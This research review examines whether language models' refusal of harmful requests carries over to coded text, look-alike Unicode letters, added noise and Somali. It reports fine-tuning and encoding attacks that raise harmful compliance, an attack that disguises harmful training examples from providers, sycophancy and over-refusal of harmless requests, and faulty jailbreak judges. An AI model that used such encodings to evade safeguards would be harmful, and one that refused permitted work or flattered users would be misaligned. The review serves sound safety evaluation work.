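### Harmful examples in the lessons

The main runs can't show by themselves that refusal fails to generalize, because the training included examples of harmful compliance in code. A model that complies in code afterward may be doing what it was trained to do. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a known attack that works in much the same way, in which Halawi and colleagues encoded harmful training examples so that each one would look harmless when a provider checked it.

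Li and colleagues therefore varied the share of harmful examples while teaching Llama 3 8B. The first two result columns below are averages over several runs. The last two show how the model responded to coded harmful requests in one representative run.

| Harmful share of the lessons | Harmful help, plain | Harmful help, coded | Refused in code | Unclear in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 40.3% | 10% | 49% |
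| 5% | 2.0% | 61.3% | 12% | 30% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% | 3% | 26% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 74.0% | 0% | 23% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 79.7% | 0% | 23% |

Even with no harmful examples, harmful compliance was 38.6 points higher in code than in plain text. Harmful examples made this gap larger.

The model had almost stopped refusing coded requests before it saw any harmful examples. In the representative run, compliance rose from 41% to 77% as the share of harmful examples rose from zero to a fifth, while unclear answers fell by 26 percentage points and refusals by only 10. The harmful examples seem to have mainly taught the model to give coherent answers to this kind of request.

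The unclear answers also make the 40.3% harder to interpret. Nearly half the answers neither helped nor refused, and it's uncertain why, though none of these came from a failure to write valid code. The model may have evaded some requests and lost track of others. Either way, harmful compliance rose much less than refusals fell.

### What harmless lessons can do to refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusal even when no code is involved. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had given almost no harmful answers. After only 100 harmless examples, compliance with harmful requests reached as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K alone substantially reduced safety in two small models. GSM8K problems made up a quarter of Li and colleagues'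 harmless material, so fine-tuning itself might have lowered refusal in code.

After the harmless lessons, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 1.7% of plain requests, so a general loss of refusal does not explain its results. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This may have helped preserve refusal, since Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early loss of refusal, although it protects less well as the amount of data grows. The lessons also contained only coded questions, which may have left the model's responses to plain text largely unchanged.

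A loss of refusal confined to the code is harder to rule out. Every harmless lesson showed a coded question being answered, so the model may have learned to answer anything written in code. A test in plain text wouldn't detect that.

Li and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to make refusals a tenth of the material used to teach the model the code. When the refusal examples were in plain text, compliance with harmful requests in code fell only from 40.3% to 38.3%. When the same examples were in code, it fell to 8.3%. Accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. The researchers conclude that refusal learned in plain text doesn't automatically transfer to the code.

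That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to refuse coded requests. Refusal may never have extended to the code, or it may have begun to extend before the lessons taught the model to answer everything in it. In either case, coded refusals would help and plain ones would do little, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. A useful test would be to teach the code only through translation exercises, with no answered questions, and then see whether the model refuses.

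The comparison with accuracy is also biased towards finding that refusal generalizes less than comprehension. About 70% of the harmless material consisted of exam questions and mathematics problems like those in the accuracy tests, so the models practised these tasks in code but never practised refusing in code. The experiment reproduces the conditions that Wei and colleagues blamed for mismatched generalization. It shows that refusal doesn't transfer reliably without practice, but the comparison included no other unpractised behaviour, so it can't show whether refusal transfers worse than other behaviours would.

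### Examples in the prompt

The in-context experiments don't change the models' weights, so fine-tuning damage can't explain their results. With only harmless examples in the prompt, Gemini's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% in plain text to 11% in code, and Claude's rose from 0% to 28%. However, a prompt full of answered questions may also encourage a model to answer the next one.

Adding the harmful examples raised Gemini's rate in code from 11% to 43.0% but lowered Claude's from 28% to 12.0%. The examples may have helped Claude recognize that a later request was harmful. If the question is how well refusal carries over without demonstrations of harmful compliance, the headline figures understate the problem for Claude and overstate it for Gemini.

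Claude's accuracy is also hard to interpret. With only harmless examples, it fell from 90% to 59% on MMLU, from 98% to 93% on ARC-Challenge and from 95% to 90% on GSM8K. Li and colleagues attribute much of the MMLU drop to caution, because Claude often withheld an answer or asked for clarification. If so, the score depends on Claude's willingness to answer as well as its ability, as the decoding scores on harmful text did, and Claude understood more of the questions than it answered correctly.

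All the models in this part of the study can reason before they answer, and Li and colleagues left the reasoning settings of Gemini and Claude at their defaults. In one run of the main test, Gemini complied with 50% of the coded harmful requests and refused 42% in code. Claude refused 79% in code and another 6% in plain English. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% and refused 70% in plain English, so it usually abandoned the code.

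Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 responded to the coded prompts with empty messages marked as refusals. Li and colleagues attribute this to new filtering by the provider and leave both models out of their results. Such a filter prevents harmful answers but may also block harmless requests in the same code, so it provides no evidence that refusal itself has generalized.

### Restating the request in plain text

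Fine-tuned models restated harmless questions in plain English but not harmful ones, which could have caused some of the gap. Li and colleagues tested this possibility by giving harmful and harmless requests the same format, in lessons without harmful examples.

| Model and format | Harmful help, plain | Harmful help, coded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original format | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, never restates | 2.0% | 41.3% |
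| Llama 3 8B, always restates | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 7B, original format | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 7B, never restates | 18.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 7B, always restates | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The gap remained when the models didn't restate any requests, so the difference in format didn't cause it. But when they restated every request, most of Llama's gap disappeared and Gemma's shrank to 3 points. Accuracy in code was about the same as in the original format. Once a harmful request appeared in plain English, the models often refused it as they normally would.

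Li and colleagues keep the original format for their main results because restating a request brings back refusal in plain text, which isn't the behaviour they want to measure. This is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses coded text. The restated results matter just as much for estimating the risk from a model in use, because models that reason in writing may decode a request on their own before answering, as o1 did in OpenAI's example.

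Measurements inside Llama 3 8B fit this account. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless plain requests using the activity in the model's layers. In layers 16 to 20 of 32, the probe had an AUC of about 99%. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On coded requests, the same probe reached only about 80% in those layers and was at chance in the first eight. Information about harm was therefore present for coded requests, but it was weaker and appeared in later layers than for plain ones.

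While the model processed each coded harmful request, the researchers then copied in some of the internal activity produced by the plain version. This reduced harmful compliance from 52% to 2% in the model that had seen no harmful examples. They interpret this as evidence that a weaker internal signal of harm contributes to the failure. A useful control would copy the same activity into harmless coded requests. If the model refused those too, the copied activity might be causing refusal regardless of what the coded text asked for.

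### Adding noise to the code

If harmful compliance depends on comprehension, making the code harder to read should reduce both. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the coded text. A tenth of the lessons were harmful. The table shows accuracy and harmful compliance on coded text.

| Noise | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
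| None | 37.0% | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| Deletion, 10% | 19.0% | 52.3% | 54.3% |
| Deletion, 20% | 2.3% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| Deletion, 40% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Replacement, 10% | 19.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Replacement, 20% | 3.3% | 18.3% | 29.7% |
| Replacement, 40% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insertion, 10% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Insertion, 20% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 60.7% |
| Insertion, 40% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

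Deletions and replacements reduced harmful compliance because the model understood less. Accuracy fell along with compliance, and at 40% noise the taught model was almost back to the untaught model's starting level.

Insertion is an exception to the pattern, because at 20% noise the model could answer hardly any exam questions but still gave harmful help with 60.7% of the requests. Li and colleagues point out that insertion leaves all the original characters in order, whereas the other two kinds of noise destroy some of them. They also argue that an exam question requires precise reading, while a model can respond to an open-ended request if it roughly understands what the request is about. The scoring rule probably widened the difference, since the model could lose the mark for one mistake in restating a question.

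To see what the model still understood, the researchers read its answers at 30% insertion noise, where accuracy was below 2% on all three tests. The model coherently answered 37% of the harmful requests and gave partly related answers to another 7%. For the matched harmless requests, the figures were 28% and 12%. The model could evidently still read many of the prompts, and it answered the harmful ones about as often as the harmless ones. These results show no sign that it refused a substantial share of the harmful requests it understood.

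This makes exam accuracy a poor basis for judging how much of a change in safety comes from lost comprehension. At this noise level, the model understood at least a quarter of the matched harmless requests well enough to follow the instruction, but an experimenter who relied on exam accuracy would conclude that it understood almost nothing.

### Flattery and stereotypes

Besides refusal, Li and colleagues tested social bias and sycophancy, which developers also try to address in post-training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user instead of giving the answer the evidence supports. Both tests used 100 examples and lessons in which a tenth of the material was harmful.

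| Model | Sycophantic answers, plain | Sycophantic answers, coded | Stereotyped answers, plain | Stereotyped answers, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 68.7% | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% | 70.3% | 7.3% | 28.7% |

In the sycophancy test, the user states an opinion and the model chooses an answer. Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain why the models agreed with the user more often in code, because they would have trouble doing so if they couldn't read the user's opinion. The code seems to have weakened the models' resistance to user pressure, although that resistance was already low in plain text.

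The bias test uses BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different social groups. In the version used here, the text doesn't contain enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "undetermined". One question is whether a janitor or a professor did better in high school. The researchers count how often the model picks the person the stereotype suggests.

This result is more ambiguous because a model that misread the questions and chose at random among the three answers would pick the stereotyped one about a third of the time, not far above GPT-4.1 mini's 28.7%. The model's high accuracy on other coded questions makes pure guessing unlikely, but some of the increase could still be ordinary error. Counting how often it picked the other person would help show whether stereotyping contributed, because random errors would be split evenly between the two people.

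## Harmless requests in the same encoding

Li and colleagues' main experiment measured how often models helped with harmful requests in an unfamiliar code, but not how often they refused harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues put matched harmful and harmless requests through the same encoding and counted how often models refused each type. One of the four models they tested refused 99% of each, which would look like good behaviour in a test with only harmful requests.

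### Matched requests in look-alike letters

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and Zhang and colleagues used all 200. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that reacts only to the topic will refuse both, while one that recognizes harm will refuse only the first. Chao and colleagues warn that some harmless requests are borderline, so refusing one isn't always a mistake.

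The encoding used homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different numbers in the Unicode character standard, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Zhang and colleagues replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes. A person would barely notice the change, but the models received about four times as many tokens per character.

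The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Tülu 3 8B, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data is public. In a separate comprehension test, they decoded between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests. They decoded the harmless ones about equally well, except for Tülu, which decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. Poor comprehension therefore can't explain most of the refusals reported below.

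### The harm gap and how much of it disappears

A judge model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each response as a refusal or not. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, and how much of it disappeared in the encoding:

gap lost = harm gap in plain text − harm gap in the encoding

A harm gap of 1 means that a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, while a gap of 0 means that it refuses both equally often. The same subtraction also works for languages.

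In plain text, Llama refused 0.92 of the harmful requests and 0.10 of the harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.82. When the requests were written in look-alike letters, it refused 0.99 of each, so the gap fell to 0, a loss of 0.82. Qwen's gap was 0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81 in plain text and 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61 in look-alike letters, a loss of 0.20.

| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Plain gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless | Encoded gap | Gap lost |
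|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 / 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 / 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 / 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.91 / 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The gap clearly shrank for the first three models. Mistral's 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.24, so its gap may not have shrunk.

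None of the four models became noticeably less likely to refuse harmful requests in this encoding, although they could read it and mismatched generalization predicts a drop in refusal. Instead, they refused many more harmless requests. Testing only harmful requests can therefore be misleading. Mistral's refusal rate on them rose from 38% to 91%, which looks like a large improvement in safety, but its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%.

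In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built their model on the base version of Llama 3.1, so Tülu and Llama began as the same pretrained model. Yet when harmless requests were written in look-alike letters, one model refused 99 and the other 48. Pretraining alone can't explain that difference, so the developers' post-training must matter a great deal.

### Comparing the models with four identical ones

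To measure how well each set of requests separates the models, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the lowest refusal rate from the highest. This spread fell from 0.57 in plain text to 0.08 in the encoding for harmful requests, but rose from 0.15 to 0.69 for harmless ones.

Even four identical models would differ slightly by chance. To estimate by how much, the researchers simulated four identical models. Each simulated model's chance of refusing a request was the share of the four real models that had refused it, so if three of the four had refused, the chance was 75%. The researchers drew a result for every simulated model on all 100 encoded requests, calculated the spread, and repeated this 20,000 times.

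For harmful requests in the encoding, the median simulated spread was 0.04, and 95% were no larger than 0.07. The observed spread of 0.08 is just above that. For harmless requests, Zhang and colleagues give the median as 0.10 in one place and 0.08 in another, but the observed spread of 0.69 is far above both.

An earlier version of the simulation gave every request the same probability of refusal. For harmful requests, its median spread was 0.05, and about 12% of its runs had a spread of at least 0.08, compared with 3% in the newer version. Zhang and colleagues call the newer version more cautious, but it can make identical models look too similar. When all four models happen to refuse a request, it treats refusal as certain, even if the true chance was only 95%. The evidence that the models differ at all on encoded harmful requests is therefore borderline.

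Llama's refusal rate on encoded harmful requests is 0.08 higher than Qwen's, but Qwen's harm gap is 0.61 larger than Llama's. Ranking the models by their refusals of harmful requests would put Llama first, even though it refused everything.

All four rates on harmful requests are also between 0.91 and 0.99, so close to the maximum of 1 that a small spread is almost inevitable. The encoding may have made the models respond more alike, or it may have made them all refuse so often that real differences no longer show. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell which. A finer measure than refused or not refused might settle it.

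### How much the announcement contributes

Unlike the plain requests, the encoded ones contained unusual characters and came inside a template, a sentence that described the text as encoded. To separate the effects of the two, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition, which put unencoded text inside the template. They ran all three conditions again, so some rates differ slightly from those above.

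| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Template only: harmful / harmless | Template and encoding: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 / 0.11 | 0.92 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.96 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.91 / 0.64 |

The total loss is the sum of two steps:

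loss from the template = gap in plain text − gap with the template only

loss from the characters = gap with the template only − gap with template and encoding

| Model | Loss from the template | Loss from the characters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in readable English because a sentence called them encoded, so most of its loss had little to do with the encoding itself. Qwen barely reacted to the template, and nearly all its loss came from the encoded characters. Researchers who only compare plain requests with encoded requests in a template can't distinguish these two models and will wrongly attribute Llama's loss, as well as Qwen's, to the encoding.

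This division adds the template first and the characters second, and the reverse order could give a different result. Zhang and colleagues did not test look-alike letters without the template. If those letters alone would have removed most of Llama's gap, adding them first would make them appear responsible. The announcement is also false in the template-only condition, so Llama may have refused partly because the text didn't match its description.

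A separate question is whether the template made Llama worse at recognizing harm or just quicker to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these with signal detection theory. It pictures a model that gives each request a danger score and refuses every request above some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals of both kinds, even if the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Their measure of that ability is

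d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that refusals don't distinguish the two kinds of request.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusal than when it prioritized answering. More explicit instructions also increased refusals but didn't reliably change d′. The three most capable models in the study were tested on only about 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the other ten.

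Applying their formula to Llama's rates, with their small correction for rates near 0 and 1, gives a d′ of about 2.7 in plain text and 1.2 with the template. The template therefore seems to have made Llama much more likely to refuse, and also made its refusals distinguish less well between harmful and harmless requests.

The template raised Mistral's harm gap from 0.36 to 0.48 but lowered its d′ from about 1.8 to 1.4. The plain-text d′ is imprecise because Mistral refused only one harmless request, but these opposite changes show a weakness of the harm gap. A model that rarely refuses anything has a small gap and can increase it just by refusing more.

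### A second alphabet

Zhang and colleagues screened seven encodings. An encoding passed for a model if the model could decode the text and a scoring fault, described below, didn't distort the harm gap. Only two encodings passed for more than one model. The second was mathematical bold, a set of Unicode letters for formulas.

| Model | Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless | Mathematical bold: harmful / harmless | Gap, look-alike letters | Gap, mathematical bold |
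|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.93 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 | not defined |

Mistral refused every request in mathematical bold, harmful or harmless, and couldn't decode any of them. Zhang and colleagues excluded it for that reason. A test with only harmful requests would have given Mistral a perfect score. Its gap of 0 between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests would have wrongly suggested that it understood the requests but didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

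The other three models decoded all the text, but their results differed from those with look-alike letters. Llama refused nearly everything in look-alike letters but only about half the requests in mathematical bold. Qwen's harm gap was almost as large in mathematical bold as in plain text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss of the harm gap depends on the combination of model and encoding.

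Tülu's result is the closest in the study to what mismatched generalization predicts. The model refused 95% of the harmful requests in plain text but only 44% in mathematical bold, although it could read that encoding perfectly. It probably gave some harmful help, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much.

These figures also limit the argument that harmful requests reveal almost nothing. Among the three models that could read mathematical bold, refusal rates on harmful requests varied widely, from 0.44 to 0.86. These rates still ranked the models differently from the harm gap, with Llama second and Tülu third, while the harm gap put Tülu second and Llama third. Both sets of requests were therefore informative in mathematical bold, whereas in look-alike letters almost all the information came from the harmless ones.

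### Three stages of one model's training

The four models differ in too many ways to show what causes the loss. Tülu 3 allows a more controlled comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. The first stage trained the model to imitate example answers, the second trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third rewarded correct solutions to math problems and exact compliance with instructions that a program could check.

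Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to all three copies.

| Copy of the model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Plain gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless | Encoded gap | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| After preference pairs | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| After checked rewards | 0.96 / 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

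From the first copy to the last, the gap rose by 0.25 in plain text and 0.26 in look-alike letters, so the shortfall between them ended about where it started. The second stage raised the gap much more in plain text than in look-alike letters, and the third did the reverse. The third stage contained no safety prompts, yet refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 61 to 48. Practice in following exact instructions may have made the model more willing to work with the encoded text, though part of a change that small could be chance.

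The change in the encoded gap from the first copy to the last is well established (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38). Over the same training, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell by five in 100, which isn't a statistically reliable change. Measuring only those refusals would have shown no change, or perhaps a slight loss of safety.

Lambert and colleagues, who developed the model, report a similar pattern on ordinary text. The average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 after imitation training to 85.5 for the final model. The score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, rose from 90.4 to 93.3.

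It is less certain that training improved the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth's d′ is about 2.7 for both the first and the last copy in plain text, and rises only from about 1.4 to 1.6 in the encoding. By this measure, the later stages mostly made the model less likely to refuse any request, which widened the harm gap because it had earlier refused so many harmless ones. These d′ values are rough because the first copy refused every harmful request in plain text and all but one in the encoding.

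Zhang and colleagues had earlier drawn a wrong conclusion from the same copies, when they measured only encoded requests. Refusals of harmless requests fell from stage to stage, so the team inferred that training was repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew the claim after finding that refusals of harmless plain-text requests were falling too.

### Echoes that count as refusals

That mistake is one of twelve measurement faults that Zhang and colleagues describe in their own work. Six of them made models look safer than they were. The researchers suspect that faults of this kind last longer because a result showing no successful attacks gives nobody a reason to look for an error.

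The judge's most instructive fault is that it counts a response as a refusal when the model only repeats the encoded request. It was instructed to do this, and to count irrelevant responses as refusals too. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,500 encoded texts with no answer attached, it labelled every one a refusal.

Two models from other developers checked a sample of the judge's labels. One classed 63% of the responses the judge had labeled refusals as echoes or irrelevant responses, and the other classed 49% that way. Such responses are unclear outputs and may come from a model that has lost track of the task.

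*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) labels failures of comprehension separately from refusals. In one example, Mistral 7B claimed to have decoded a Base64 request about ransomware and then produced the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Zhang and colleagues' judge would probably have counted that as a refusal.

They recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected the result if the gap moved by more than half the width of its own 95% interval. Look-alike letters passed this check for all four models. Llama's gap moved by only 0.002, so the finding that it treated harmful and harmless requests alike still holds. Its refusal rate of 0.99 is less certain because the check removed 26 of its 100 responses to harmless requests as echoes. The true rate may be closer to three quarters.

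As a side effect, the check rejected results with large harm gaps somewhat more often than results with small ones, and a large gap in an encoding is evidence against the collapse that Zhang and colleagues report. They acknowledge this but keep the check because without it they would have to include results made up mostly of echoes.

### Missed decodings and false successes

A second fault was that the exact-match rule counted nearly verbatim decodings as failures. Correcting it changed 328 results across two models from "could not decode" to "decoded". If an experimenter analyses only the requests a model understood, wrongly excluding requests that it decoded and then helped with makes the model look safer than it is.

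A third fault made models look more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used a judge to detect successful attacks, meaning responses that gave harmful help. When they tested it on answers to harmless plain-text requests, it wrongly marked between 61% and 70% of them as successful attacks. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was always within 0.01 of the share of requests that models didn't refuse, so it was only detecting the absence of a refusal. The researchers therefore discarded all their figures for harmful compliance, and their study can't show how much harmful help any model gave.

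Attacks can avoid a refusal much more often than they get harmful help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. One of its two test sets contained 330 GPT-4o mini responses to attacks, none of which were refusals. Humans counted 73 of them (22%) as successful attacks. JailbreakBench's judging method agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of these responses, but about a third of the successes it reported were false. The most accurate method, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers them. It wrongly reported success for 3.9% of the failed attacks.

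Another fault affected a test of the models' internal representations. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, like the one Li and colleagues used, to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text. It also separated the encoded versions almost perfectly, which suggested that the models still represented harmfulness without acting on it. But the researchers had trained the probe on the plain versions of the same 200 requests, and it was partly recognizing individual requests. When they tested it on new requests, its AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, and they withdrew the result. It remains unknown whether the encoding weakens a model's internal representation of harmfulness or only the link between that representation and refusal.

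### Beyond small models and one encoding

The main comparison depends on one encoding and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues chose their encodings and scoring thresholds using the same 200 requests they report results on, so a repeat with new requests would be valuable. Repeating the runs with the original requests changed the harm gap by 0.01 to 0.06, too little to cast doubt on the large differences.

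There is little earlier work to compare this with. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that change the form of a request, and only one reported how often models refused harmless requests in the changed form. In that study, by Handa and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B's rate of wrongly treating harmless requests as unsafe reached 40% in one encoding.

Repeating the experiment on commercial models would also require separating the model's refusals from blocks by the provider's filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% before Claude Opus 5 could finish answering, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If a filter blocks most encoded requests, the harm gap reflects the filter's behavior and leaves the model's own refusals unmeasured.

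Filters can make the same mistake as Llama. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small model that screens requests for other models. On a Russian-language test, it wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 ordinary harmless requests, or 1.6%. When the researchers altered the form of harmless requests, it flagged 500 of 3,599, or 13.9%. Testing only ordinary text would have underestimated the false-alarm rate on altered requests by a factor of about eight.

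## Requests in Somali

More than 20 million people speak Somali, far more than write to chatbots in look-alike letters. Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench* pairs 100 harmful English requests with Somali versions. In May 2026 its author, a native speaker, used it to test four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All four refused far less often in Somali than in English. Three of them could hardly use Somali, however, which weakens the evidence that refusal generalizes less far than comprehension.

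### Refusal rates in two languages

The requests come from HarmBench and AdvBench and cover seven kinds of harm. Each model received the same English system prompt in both conditions, which instructed it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 766 of the 800 responses as refused, complied or unclear. It declined to label the other 34, so the author labelled those by hand.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Difference |
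|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 93 points |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 78 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 25% | 68 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

Qwen's English figure comes from Unkad Labs' public results board. The board's other rates are up to 3 points lower than the final ones, probably because it leaves out hand-labelled responses, so Qwen's true figure may be slightly higher.

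Because each request exists in both languages, the author used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the requests whose outcome changed. If language made no difference, a change from refusal to non-refusal would be as likely as the reverse. Llama refused every request in English, so all 93 of its changes were from refusal to non-refusal. The probability of a split that lopsided is 2 × (1/2)^93, or about 2 in 10^28. For Gemma, with 40 changes, it is about 2 in a trillion. The author also resampled the 100 pairs 10,000 times, and the 95% interval for the difference was above zero for every model.

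Chance therefore can't explain the drop. But both tests use only whether each response was a refusal, so they give the same result whether a model wrote a fluent guide to fraud or broken Somali.

### Sorting the responses that weren't refusals

Qwen refused 25 of the Somali requests, complied with 4 and gave 71 unclear answers. The unclear ones were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Leaving them out gives the refusal rate among interpretable responses:

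refused ÷ (refused + complied) = 25 ÷ (25 + 4) = 86%

The model now seems to have lost very few of its refusals, rather than nearly three quarters. With only 29 interpretable responses, the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 69% to 95%, and those 29 requests may not be typical of the 100.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on how many of the non-refusals were unclear. The next table shows the result for each model if none, half or nine tenths of them were unclear. Qwen's actual share was 95%.

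| Model | Refused | None unclear | Half unclear | Nine tenths unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 7% | 13% | 43% |
| Aya 23 8B | 5 | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 60% | 75% | 94% |

In three of the four models, including Qwen, unclear answers were the main alternative to refusal. Gemma's rate stays at or above 60% under any assumption. Llama and Aya refused so few requests that a few more or fewer compliant answers would change their rates a great deal.

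The refusal rate among interpretable responses is also biased, because it can make a model with poor Somali look more cautious than it is. A refusal can be one memorized sentence, whereas help usually takes several sentences that make sense together. Such a model may be able to refuse clearly but not to help clearly, and the calculation then excludes its failed attempts to help as unclear.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and sorted their responses into the same three categories. Refusals fell from 78.1% in English to an average of 62.7% across six African languages, not including Somali. Of that 15.4-point drop, 14.0 points were matched by an increase in off-target answers and only 1.4 by an increase in harmful help. Among interpretable responses, refusals fell from about 83% to 78%.

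### Fifty harmless requests

To test comprehension, the author later gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali and labelled the answers by hand.

| Model | On topic | Helpful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 32% | 4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 22% | 2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Llama and Aya each gave one helpful answer, and Qwen gave none. Even without safety training, Llama would probably have given useful help with only a few of the 100 harmful requests. The 93-point drop in its refusal rate shows that it stopped refusing, but it had almost no ability in Somali, so its refusal could hardly have lagged behind its ability.

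The control also shows that Qwen's 86% is not evidence that it recognized harm in Somali. Qwen refused six of the harmless requests and gave no on-topic answer to the others, so all of its interpretable responses to harmless requests were refusals.

Aya's figures are stranger, since it refused 34% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones. The two sets of requests weren't matched, and different judges labelled the answers. One judge might count an answer such as "I can't help with that language" as a refusal, while the other might count it as unclear. Somali isn't among the 23 languages Aya officially supports.

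Other tests also suggest that small models read Somali badly. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about short passages, on which guessing would score 25%. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.6% correctly in English and 32.7% in Somali. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a similar gap in four lower-resource languages, in which four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify only 10.0 to 48.4% of harmful goals, compared with 99.2% in English.

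Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had native-speaker annotators judge whether a model understood each harmful request in Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8% of them, much as in Somali. The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the requests in Yoruba but only 50% in English, where it refused 47%. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to read Yoruba better than English, so the annotators probably marked many of its short refusals as showing no understanding. A control with harmless requests would avoid this problem.

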